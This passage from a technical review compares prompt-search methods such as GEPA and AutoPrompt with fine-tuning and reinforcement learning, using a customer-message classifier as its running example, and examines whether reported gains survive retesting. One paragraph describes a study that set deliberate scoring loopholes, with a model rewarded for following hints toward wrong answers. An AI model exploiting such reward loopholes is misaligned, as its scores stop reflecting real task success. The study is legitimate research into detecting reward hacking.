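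A supervisor could read these prompts but would learn almost nothing about how to classify a review. Shi and colleagues suggest that the prompts work because they are on the right topic and correct the model's bias towards some answers, neither of which requires stating a rule. If the model tends to answer "positive" whatever the review, a word like "disappointing" makes "negative" more likely.

### Searching among fluent sentences

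A search can keep prompts fluent by having a language model write the candidates, instead of penalizing nonsense. *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) gives GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, some examples of a task and has it continue the text with a possible instruction. For pairs of numbers and their sums, the candidates might include "Combine the numbers" and "Return the output". The program scores each candidate by the probability the model assigns to the correct answers when given that candidate as a prompt. It keeps the best few, cuts them off at a random point, and has the model write new endings, so that "Combine the" might become "Combine both arguments".

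Singh and colleagues compared the results with AutoPrompt and with handwritten prompts on four sentiment data sets. They ran both searches on GPT-J, then used the same prompts with the much larger GPT-3. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model doing the classification | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Handwritten | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 85 | 78 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-3 | 76 | 54 | 72 | 55 |

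On GPT-J, iPrompt's fluent prompts beat AutoPrompt's strings on all four data sets. When moved to GPT-3, AutoPrompt's strings were no better on average than no prompt, while the fluent prompts kept most of their benefit. Deng and colleagues had found that nonsense prompts often still work on other models, but they tested only RoBERTa and GPT-2 models, all much smaller than GPT-3. A company that expects to replace its model every few months has a practical reason to prefer fluent text. Handwritten prompts still beat iPrompt's on two of the four data sets with GPT-3, including SST-2, where they scored 90.5% against iPrompt's 82.4%.

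Fluent prompts again did not always describe the task. On simple mathematical tasks, iPrompt's top prompt contained a correct keyword 60% of the time, compared with 13% for AutoPrompt. On two collections of language tasks, the rates were 37% compared with 7%, and 28% compared with 8%. For one of the sentiment data sets, the top prompt was "The result was due to:", which is ordinary English but not an instruction to judge sentiment.

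### Recovering words from trained prompts

If soft prompts are more accurate than prompts made of words, it might be possible to train a soft prompt and then translate it into words. Khashabi and colleagues showed that replacing each vector with the nearest word does not work, so later methods use a language model for the translation.

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) presents InSPEcT, a method that uses the model a soft prompt was trained for to describe that prompt in words. InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt and copies the internal vectors computed at one layer. It then starts a second run on a text that lists several task descriptions and ends in placeholders, replaces the placeholders' vectors with the copied ones, and lets the model continue the list. For a soft prompt trained on SST-2, the result could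 be "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Soft prompts with higher accuracy generally produced better descriptions.

Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for shortcuts on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Some words in SNLI happen to occur mostly with one label. The team had the model describe the features each soft prompt used. When the description contained one of those words, the model tended to predict the associated label too often for sentence pairs with that word. When it did not, the average bias was about zero. This correlation is some evidence that the descriptions reflect what the prompts do, but the team did not edit a description and check whether the model's behaviour changed to match. They also do not offer the descriptions as replacements for the soft prompts.

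*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* tests the recovered text as a prompt. Its translator is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA on pairs of soft prompts and task descriptions. The study used 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing, including classification, summarization and translation between languages. For each test task, the translator generated ten versions of the prompt, and the study kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples.

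With the translated prompts, the model's average ROUGE-L score was 0.22, or 32% of the 0.70 it scored with the original soft prompts. InSPEcT retained 13%. Unlike classification accuracy, ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the output in the same order, so a good answer in different words loses points.

The correct task descriptions scored only 0.236 on the training tasks, and the translations scored close to the correct descriptions on the test tasks. Most of the gap between the translations and the soft prompts therefore reflects the difference between any short description without examples and vectors trained on 450 examples of the task, so it does not mean that the translation lost 68% of what the soft prompts contained. Some of what the vectors learn may be the expected wording of the answers.

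The translator learned from descriptions of tasks, not from descriptions of what each soft prompt makes the model do, which limits its use for auditing. With one soft prompt, the model classified only 41% of the test sentences correctly, yet the translator listed all five classes correctly. The paper suggests that the soft prompt may have contained the right instructions and that the model failed to carry them out. Either way, a reader of the translation would not have known that accuracy was low. The translator could also get the task completely wrong. Given a soft prompt for grading film reviews on a five-point scale, it described sorting messages into invitations, requests to retweet, and information.

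Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, worked on a related problem, which is to find a natural question that leads a model to a given answer. They argue that searches produce nonsense because they look only at how probable the prompt makes the answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a question q given an answer a is proportional to P(a|q) × P(q), so a good question should have a low value of

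−log P(a|q) − log P(q)

The second term is the same prior that gave likely text a tighter guarantee in the generalization bounds. BayesPrompt starts with a question from a model trained to write text backwards from the answer. It then repeatedly proposes replacing, inserting or deleting words, and accepts each change at random, with odds that favour better questions. If it runs for long enough, it samples questions in proportion to their probability.

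The team tested BayesPrompt with a model of 1 billion weights on 371 pairs of questions and answers. Its questions were more fluent than any other method's, but they made the answer slightly less probable than the original questions did. For the answer "Roger Federer", it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". A language model judged BayesPrompt's question the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. The study measured answer probability and fluency, not classification accuracy. Each question has to produce a single answer, whereas the phone company's prompt has to produce the right class for thousands of different messages.

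### What causes the loss of accuracy

The quality of the prompt search can affect accuracy more than a readability requirement does. Deng and colleagues ran AutoPrompt and RLPrompt on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class. AutoPrompt scored 75.0% and RLPrompt 92.5%. Neither method required readable prompts, so readability cannot explain the 17.5-point difference. That difference is larger than the 10 points Patel and colleagues lost when they added the perplexity term.

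The effect of a prompt's length can also be mistaken for an effect of its readability. Deng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL rewrite negative Yelp reviews as positive ones and the reverse, and gave the results a combined score for content, style and grammar. Their search produced nonsense prompts that averaged 61.4. When they restricted each token to the 20 that a language model ranked most likely, the prompts' perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, and the score fell to about 47. But these fluent prompts were only five tokens long, and one of them was "I love my life (". A longer handwritten prompt, which introduced the output as a rewrite of the text that was "more positive" or "more negative", scored 62.3. This prompt was readable and did as well as the nonsense ones, but a search limited to five tokens could not have found it. Wording still mattered, since two other handwritten prompts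 scored 50.5 and 47.4.

The starting point of the search also affects how readable its questions are. Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave BayesPrompt's objective to a token-swapping search similar to AutoPrompt. When the search started from random tokens, its questions were much less fluent than real ones. Starting from the backwards model's questions made it broadly comparable to BayesPrompt, with some loss of answer probability. The objective was the same both times, so it cannot have caused the unreadable results.

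Small models also have trouble following readable instructions. Singh and colleagues gave models of different sizes the instruction "Return the ___ of the inputs" for four arithmetic tasks, and filled the blank with the right or the wrong operation. GPT-J and GPT-3 were accurate only with the right operation, but smaller models failed even with it. If a model cannot follow an instruction, a search for accuracy will not favor that instruction over an irrelevant string that happens to help. This may be why DistilGPT2, with about one-seventieth as many weights as GPT-J, ended up with prompts like "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". Similarly, when Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 models to rewrite reviews, handwritten prompts did worse than searched ones on the smallest models but generally better on the largest.

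Some loss may remain even with a good search, because soft prompts can use vectors that no word has. Two of the studies used GPT-2 large on the same data sets, which allows a rough comparison of accuracy in percent:

| Type of prompt | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt (Khashabi and colleagues) | 92.4 | 88.1 |
| Tokens chosen for accuracy only (Shi and colleagues) | 87.6 | 74.6 |
| Tokens chosen for accuracy and fluency (Shi and colleagues) | 88.9 | 76.4 |

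The studies differed in prompt length and other details, so the exact accuracy gaps are unreliable. Still, most of the accuracy loss comes from replacing free vectors with tokens of any kind, and the fluency term does not increase it. Part of that loss may be due to a weak search over ten-token prompts.

These experiments show that lowering a prompt's perplexity can reduce accuracy in a very small model, and that a soft prompt can beat short strings of words whether or not those strings make sense. They do not establish how much accuracy readable prompts lose in general. None of them involved searching for full-length instructions on a large model and comparing the result with fine-tuning on the same labels. That would require a search method that works with whole sentences, such as the newer optimizers in which a language model reads the errors a prompt produced and rewrites the prompt.

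## Searching for better instructions compared with reinforcement learning

iPrompt had a model continue a text with a possible instruction. With larger models, researchers can ask for an instruction outright, or ask what is wrong with an existing one. In 2025 one method of this kind, GEPA, scored higher than reinforcement learning on the same model, with far fewer trial runs. In 2026 studies that trained for longer, reinforcement learning mostly came out ahead.

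### How language models came to write prompts

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. The method gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it to infer the instruction. APE collects many answers, tries each as a prompt on a few labelled examples, and tests only the promising ones on more. On 24 simple language tasks, APE's instructions scored 0.810 with OpenAI's InstructGPT, compared with 0.749 for human-written instructions. Asking the model for variations on the top instructions improved the pool's overall quality but seldom produced a new best one.

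Unlike APE, ProTeGi, the method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), uses a prompt's mistakes to improve it. A model reads the prompt together with examples where it failed, writes a criticism, and then edits the prompt to remove the flaw. The criticism guides changes to the prompt much as a gradient guides changes to the weights in fine-tuning. ProTeGi keeps several of the best prompts from each round for the next. A survey, *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), cites gains of up to 31% over the starting prompts, on tasks that included sentiment analysis and fake news detection.

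Two other methods learn from scores alone. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) describes OPRO as showing a model earlier prompts with their scores and asking for a better one. MIPROv2 searches for instructions and demonstrations together. The version run in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) drafts 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations, then tries combinations of them. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of which combinations are likely to score well and uses that model to choose the next combination.

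### One round of GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) uses written criticism, as ProTeGi does, but chooses which prompt to improve in a different way. It can handle systems with several prompts, such as one that writes a search query and another that answers the question, and rewrites one prompt at a time.

Suppose the phone company starts with prompt A, which only names the three classes. Two earlier rounds have produced B, which adds a rule about disputed charges, and C, which reserves cancellation for customers who ask to end their contract. GEPA has scored all three prompts on five validation messages, giving 1 for a correct class:

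| Prompt | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Message 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

GEPA first picks a parent prompt. The candidates are the prompts that have the top score, alone or tied, on at least one message. GEPA drops A because B does at least as well on every message and better on two. B has a top score on four messages and C on two, so GEPA chooses B with probability 4/6 and C with probability 2/6. A search that always built on the prompt with the highest average would choose B every time and never build on C, the only prompt that gets message 5 right.

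Suppose GEPA chooses C. It runs C on a minibatch of three training messages and keeps a trace of each run, including any reasoning the model wrote. A feedback function adds a score and a comment. "You charged me twice, fix it or I'm leaving" went to cancellation, and the comment is that it belongs in billing because the customer wants a charge corrected. "No signal since the storm" correctly went to technical. "I want money back for the three days my line was down" went to technical but belongs in billing because it is a refund request.

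A language model then reads prompt C, the traces and the comments, and looks for the cause of the errors. Both errors come from sorting messages by what they mention instead of what the customer wants. The model writes prompt D, which keeps C's rule and adds that a request for a refund or a corrected charge is billing, even if the customer mentions an outage or threatens to leave. GEPA runs D on the same three messages and would discard it if it did no better than C. D gets all three right and C got one, so GEPA keeps D and scores it on the five validation messages.

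Suppose D gets every message right except message 4. It does at least as well as C on every message, so GEPA drops C and chooses B or D as the next parent with equal probability. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

A rollout is one run of the system on one example, followed by scoring. This round took 11: three for C, three for D and five for validation. With 300 validation examples, as in many of Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, validation alone would take 300 rollouts. They report that GEPA uses most of its rollouts for validation, and that it reached its best prompts after only 79 to 737 rollouts on training examples. The choice of parents also matters. On four tasks, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always built on the best prompt and 5.1 with a search like ProTeGi's.

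### GEPA against GRPO on the same model

The reinforcement learning method in the comparison was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which changes the weights. The model answers the same input several times, and each answer receives a score r. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

(r − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

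so that answers better than their group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, an openly available model from Alibaba, and used the same labelled examples. GRPO ran 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | What the system has to do | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
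| IFBench | Obey exact rules about the form of an answer | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | Find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Get help from an outside model without leaking private details | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve varied mathematics problems | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
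| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, AIME-2025, GRPO raised the starting score by 10.7 points and GEPA raised it by 4.7. GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question out of about 123, so it could easily be due to chance.

HotpotQA and HoVer account for nearly all of the difference in the averages. The two tasks use almost the same program, which searches Wikipedia, summarizes what it finds and searches again. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, GEPA expanded that line into a page of advice, including that the first search had already used the original question and that the new query should target the missing information. This could hardly be inferred from the starting prompt, so part of GEPA's gain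 came from adding information that a careful person would have included at the beginning. The phone company's staff would probably write a better first draft, leaving less for a prompt search to add.

Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its score by 9.0 points on average, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A LoRA update for Qwen3 8B could not be applied to GPT-4.1 Mini, because its matrices fit only the model they were trained on.

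### Why written feedback may carry more information than a score

Agrawal and colleagues argue that language is a richer medium for learning than a single number. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per run. GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average, so if every answer is wrong, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In the HoVer experiments, by contrast, GEPA's feedback listed the correct articles the system had found and those it had missed.

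*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an artificial task in which the model had to find a path between two points in a network. At first the model almost never succeeded. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. When the researchers alternated reinforcement learning with GEPA, whose feedback showed where each path went wrong, the model began to earn rewards around step 50.

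GEPA differed from GRPO in two ways. It changed text rather than weights, and it learned from comments rather than scores. The results therefore do not show how much of GEPA's lead came from the comments.

The argument is also weaker for classification. If the phone company's model picks the wrong class out of three, a score of zero leaves two possibilities, and naming the correct class adds at most one more bit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers, also uses the correct class, so it would not have GRPO's disadvantage, but Agrawal and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. None of their six tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of classes. HoVer was originally a set of claims to verify, but they scored the system only on the articles it retrieved. Comments would help a classifier more if staff had recorded why they chose each label, and GEPA can use such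 explanations.

### What happens when reinforcement learning runs longer

The scores in the table come from GRPO with LoRA at rank 16. Agrawal and colleagues also tried GRPO with full fine-tuning and found a similar gap, but only on a simplified version of HoVer with two searches. The small rollout budget is a more serious concern. After 24,000 rollouts, GRPO had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, and they note that other teams typically use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

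Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran an independent comparison on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using three tasks with deliberate loopholes in the scoring. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned a reward for following it. They trained with LoRA until the scores levelled off, which took about 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA. On two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, even though much stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the prompts. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 10 to 20 times what Agrawal and colleagues used with LoRA. Their lower rate may be another reason their GRPO runs gained so little, though the models and tasks were different.

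Biddulph and Carroll found some evidence that the search had missed better prompts. In a task about building a chain of words, showing GEPA the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning raised the reward by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case, the prompt described the right strategy, but the model did not follow it consistently. The model had to repeat an earlier answer to earn the reward, but the user's message told it not to anchor on that answer. When the researchers deleted that line, the same prompt's reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

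Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, the model from the original GEPA comparison, for much longer. In CodeIO, the model must give the output of a piece of code, and HoVer-hard is a difficult version of HoVer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA alone | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
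| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat GEPA alone by about 11 points on CodeIO and 10 on HoVer-hard. The CodeIO result came after 1,100 training steps of 256 rollouts each, or about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times the budget in the original comparison. Lakshya Agrawal and Matei Zaharia worked on both this study and GEPA, so the study is not independent, but their involvement makes the result more persuasive because it goes against GEPA's best-known claim. According to the abstract, prompt optimization alone typically cannot match the gains from changing the weights.

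GEPA's main advantage is therefore that it gets most of its gain from a few thousand rollouts, whereas reinforcement learning may need hundreds of thousands to reach a higher score. A company that pays for every run, or that uses a commercial model whose weights it cannot change, may still prefer GEPA.

### When a prompt search has little to find

GEPA does not help on every task. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, ran it on a model with 4 billion weights and saw an improvement on IFBench but none on AIME. They explain the difference by separating two reasons why prompts receive different scores. Some prompts really are better, and a model also answers the same question differently each time. If a model solves a problem with probability p and the search samples M answers, the variance of the measured success rate is

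p(1 − p) / M

For p = 0.5 and M = 8, the standard deviation of the measured success rate is about 0.18, so two prompts whose true success rates differ by 5 points will often be ranked in the wrong order. This noise was larger than the real differences between prompts on AIME, but smaller on IFBench.

Adding more problems did not fix this on AIME. Different problems favour different prompts, so the prompts' average scores become more alike as the set grows. Gao and colleagues did better by selecting the two problems whose results depended most on the prompt. A prompt they developed on just those two problems also improved results on other reasoning tests.

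The phone company's task probably resembles IFBench more than AIME, because a rule about refunds applies to every refund request. But if the model already follows the rule without being told, the search will again find little difference between prompts.

GEPA also needs enough model calls to improve on the starting prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs limited to 250 calls ended with that prompt unchanged, compared with 5% of runs given 1,000 calls.

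Results also depend on which examples the rewriting model sees. Zhou and Cheng built a search similar to GEPA and compared nine ways of choosing these examples. The same model, with 9 billion weights, did the tasks and rewrote the prompts. Showing the model only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points over five tasks. Most of this gain came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the same approach lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.2%. The highest GPQA score came from a run that kept its starting prompt. No approach was best on every task, and the gains may not always hold up in repeated tests.

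### Changing the prompt and the weights together

A company can also combine prompt optimization with fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) proposed BetterTogether, which alternates between the two. Both steps start by running the model on the training examples and keeping the runs that end in a correct answer. The prompt step searches for the small set of these runs that scores best when added to the prompt as demonstrations, so the prompt gains worked examples rather than better rules. The weight step fine-tunes the model on the correct runs with LoRA.

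The team tried three models on question answering, arithmetic and a small classification task, and some combination of the two steps was best in seven of the nine cases. The classification task was Iris, in which the model has to name the species of a flower from its measurements. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Steps | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 |
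| Prompt | 57.3 | 56.7 | 79.3 |
| Prompt, prompt | 59.3 | 64.0 | 82.0 |
| Weights | 29.3 | not possible | 37.3 |
| Weights, prompt | 66.7 | not possible | 78.7 |
| Prompt, weights, prompt | 52.7 | 65.3 | 79.3 |

On Iris, prompts did far better than weight updates, but the fine-tuning was unusually weak. The fine-tuned Mistral model scored below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three species. It had trained only on its own few correct answers, and Llama 2 produced too few to train on. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would have used the correct species for all 50 training flowers. The test set also had only 50 flowers, so each one changes a run's accuracy by two percentage points.

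*ClusterFewshot* (2026) later repeated the procedure on arithmetic problems with the newer Qwen2.5-7B and found little benefit from the extra weight step. With its own method of choosing demonstrations, accuracy was 87.8% from the prompt step alone and 87.9% when a weight step came first. The weight step raised accuracy by 1.6 points with the method Soylu and colleagues had used, and lowered it by 1.8 points with MIPROv2.

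Tiwari and colleagues improved on reinforcement learning alone by returning to GEPA throughout training. Running GEPA once and then training the weights was no better than training the weights alone. The model seemed to learn during training what the prompt would have provided. Their method runs GEPA again after every six weight updates and keeps up to eight prompts in use. The model answers each problem under several of these prompts, and training compares all the answers as one group. This added about two to three points over reinforcement learning alone. GEPA increased rollouts per step by 18% to 48%, but the model needed fewer steps to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone, so it used fewer rollouts in total. *P^2O* (2026) also combines the two, but runs GEPA only on examples that the model finds hard.

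These hybrids are harder to audit than a prompt on an unchanged model, because some of what the system has learned is in the weights. Tiwari and colleagues tested the trained weights and the final prompt separately. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the original weights with the final prompt scored 10.6%, and the trained weights with the final prompt scored 21.2%. On mathematics, almost the entire gain came from the weights. The weights and prompt had also adapted to each other, since replacing the final HoVer-hard prompt with one that GEPA had developed for the original model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%. A supervisor who edited such a prompt could lower accuracy for reasons that its text doesn't show.

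The word-chain experiment by Biddulph and Carroll offers a way around this. They used the model trained by reinforcement learning only as a teacher, and ran the resulting prompt on the original weights. The company would pay for the training and might give up some accuracy, but everything the system had learned for the task would be in text its staff could read.

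## How often prompt optimization gains survive repeated tests

A prompt search keeps the prompt that scored best on its labelled examples, so part of the measured gain may be luck. Researchers can estimate how much of the gain is luck by repeating the search and scoring each resulting prompt on examples the search never used. Several studies from 2026 did this and found that many gains were small or absent, while a few were large.

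### Seventy-two searches on one model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, compared six search methods, including APE and OPRO, on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of the four tasks were assessing the quality of answers, one was responding to requests from real users, and one was summarizing news articles. Each search tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, and the team tested the best-scoring prompt on 100 other questions. They ran every combination of method and task three times, for a total of 72 runs.

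In 49% of the runs, the optimized prompt scored below the zero-shot prompt. This would also happen if optimized prompts were on average exactly as good as the original, since noise would put about half of them on each side. The figure is therefore evidence of no overall gain, not of damage in half the cases. It also hides a large difference between tasks:

| Task | Zero-shot score | Average scores of the six methods |
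|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench (assessing answers) | 82.4 | 81.4 to 83.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (assessing answers) | 68.0 | 69.3 to 74.8 |
| WildBench (user requests) | 68.9 | 65.1 to 69.6 |
| XSum (summaries) | 76.0 | 74.7 to 76.6 |

All six methods helped on HelpSteer2, by up to 6.8 points. On the other tasks, the best method gained 1.1 points or less.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to what they call the "can but doesn't" pattern. HelpSteer2 requires rubric ratings in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Haiku can write this format but produces ordinary prose unless told otherwise. Every method that scored 74 or more had found the required structure. The other three tasks accept ordinary prose, so a search had little to correct. The phone company's rule that a disputed charge counts as billing would probably fit the pattern too, because a model can follow the rule but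 is unlikely to apply it unprompted.

The team came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and only one of the four tasks supports it directly. It also depends on the model. When the team repeated the experiment on Amazon's Nova Lite, only one method improved scores on HelpSteer2, while four improved scores on Feedback-Bench.

Before starting a search, they recommend writing 10 to 20 prompts, scoring them on 20 new questions, and continuing only if the best one beats the zero-shot prompt by more than 2 points. This small test separated their four tasks correctly. It would work badly for a classifier, where one message in 20 changes accuracy by 5 points and the best prompt would usually pass the threshold by luck.

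### How choosing the best prompt inflates its score

Suppose the phone company has a prompt that classifies 85% of all messages correctly, and tests it on 500 of them. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016

or 1.6 points. Now suppose a search produces 36 prompts that are all exactly this good, with independent errors. The highest of 36 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.12 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will look about 3.4 points better than it is. With only 35 test messages, the standard error is 6.0 points. The best of ten equal prompts lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and will look about 9 points better.

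In practice the errors are not independent, because every prompt faces the same messages. If the test happens to contain many hard messages, all the scores fall together and the ranking doesn't change. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that only items that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong add noise to a comparison. If any two of the prompts differ in this way on a share d of the n messages, the best one will look better than it is by about

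k × √(d / 2n)

where k is 2.12 for 36 prompts and 1.54 for ten. Independent prompts with 85% accuracy would differ on 25.5% of messages, which gives 3.4 points again. Real prompts differ less. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models on ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When a model switched from its usual prompt to one optimized for a different model, 90.4% of its answers stayed the same. Taking d as 10% reduces the effect by more than a third:

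| Test messages | Equal prompts compared | Overstatement with independent errors | Overstatement if d is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36 | 3.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 3.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 35 | 10 | 9.3 points | 5.8 points |

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias arises whenever researchers use the same labelled data to choose a prompt and to report its performance. A supervisor who writes ten prompts by hand and keeps the best one has the same problem as an automatic search.

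*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports two searches that show why the number of attempts matters. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. One search used GEPA and the other used SkillOpt, which edits a page of advice that the model reads before each problem. Both gained 6.0 points on the examples they used for selection. GEPA compared 3 prompts on 100 problems, and in simulations with no true improvement, luck produced a gain of more than 4.9 points only 5% of the time. SkillOpt made 20 comparisons on 50 problems, and in simulations of that search, luck produced more than 6.2 points half the time. On 250 new problems, GEPA's prompt raised accuracy by 5.6 points, from 85.2% to 90.8%, while SkillOpt's advice raised it by only 0.4 points.

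### Real and apparent gains in classification

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, applied this kind of check to classifiers. One of their data sets was CivilComments, where the model decides whether an online comment is toxic. The comments fall into eight groups by the identity they mention, such as female, Muslim or black. They reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest balanced accuracy among the eight groups. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B, they compared a starting prompt with 36 others. Optimizers such as APE, ProTeGi and GEPA produced 25 of these, and the other 11 changed only the starting prompt's rule for doubtful comments.

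The best of the 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 0.019. To estimate how large a gain chance alone would produce, Marchenko and Somov drew 4,000 random samples from the test comments, using the same sample for every prompt to preserve the errors that prompts had in common. They subtracted each prompt's observed gain, which made all the prompts equal on average, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each sample. These largest gains averaged 0.027, so the best real prompt gained less than the best of 36 equal prompts would gain on average by chance. For balanced accuracy on the whole test, the chance figure was 0.008. The worst-group figure is higher because each group contains only about 400 comments and because the lowest group often changes from sample to sample.

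Most of the prompts made the model clearly stricter or more lenient, but losses on one class offset gains on the other. None significantly raised balanced accuracy on the whole test.

The results were better on MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The largest worst-group gain was 0.038, compared with 0.014 expected by chance. On the whole test, 15 of 33 prompts significantly improved balanced accuracy, by up to 0.023. A worst-group score can also understate an improvement. In a toxicity test covering six languages, one GEPA prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, from 0.721 to 0.782. German became the worst at 0.745, so the worst-group gain was only 0.024.

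Hu and Tang measured how far GEPA's validation scores overstate its gains. They used two classification tasks, TREC and Banking77, and a set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K. TREC involves sorting questions into 50 types. Banking77 involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, so it resembles the phone company's task. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a larger Qwen model wrote the prompts. GEPA selected prompts on 16 validation items, and Hu and Tang scored the selected prompts on 600 new items. The table gives average gains in points over repeated searches.

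| Task | Starting prompt | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on 600 new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Basic | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | Basic | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | Basic | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC | Best from earlier GEPA runs | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77 | Best from earlier GEPA runs | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The 19-point gain on TREC is far too large to be luck on 600 items, so prompt optimization can greatly improve a classifier. But most of that gain came from fixing a poor first draft. When Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B rewrite its own one-sentence prompts, the first round of rewriting produced at least 90% of the final gain on both classification tasks. After that, only 7% of rewrites on one task and 20% on the other improved the prompt.

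With 256 validation items and the basic starting prompts, GEPA's reported gains came within 3 points of its true gains. The true gains hardly differed from those with the small validation set, so the small set mainly made GEPA's reported gains less accurate. MIPROv2 also chose better prompts with more items, gaining 11.4 points on TREC with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

Hu and Tang recommend scoring both the original and the final prompt on items that the search did not use. In their rewriting experiments, scoring on 64 such items removed the average bias but left a typical error of 5.7 points. The company would need a few hundred messages to reliably detect a gain of a few points.

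### What the successful prompts changed

A gain that holds up on new examples may come from finishing within the output limit or using an accepted answer format, rather than from better judgement. Giummarra and colleagues examined every MATH-500 problem on which GEPA's prompt changed DeepSeek's result. The new prompt gained 18 correct results and lost 4. Under the old prompt, the model had reached its output limit without giving an answer in 12 of the 18 cases. In the other 6, it had given an equivalent answer in a form that the scoring program did not accept, such as "106" instead of "106°". They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected a mathematical mistake.

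This matches the "can but doesn't" pattern, and the gain is still useful to anyone who needs answers in that form. GEPA also raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.828 to 0.904, but the team did not examine those answers in the same way.

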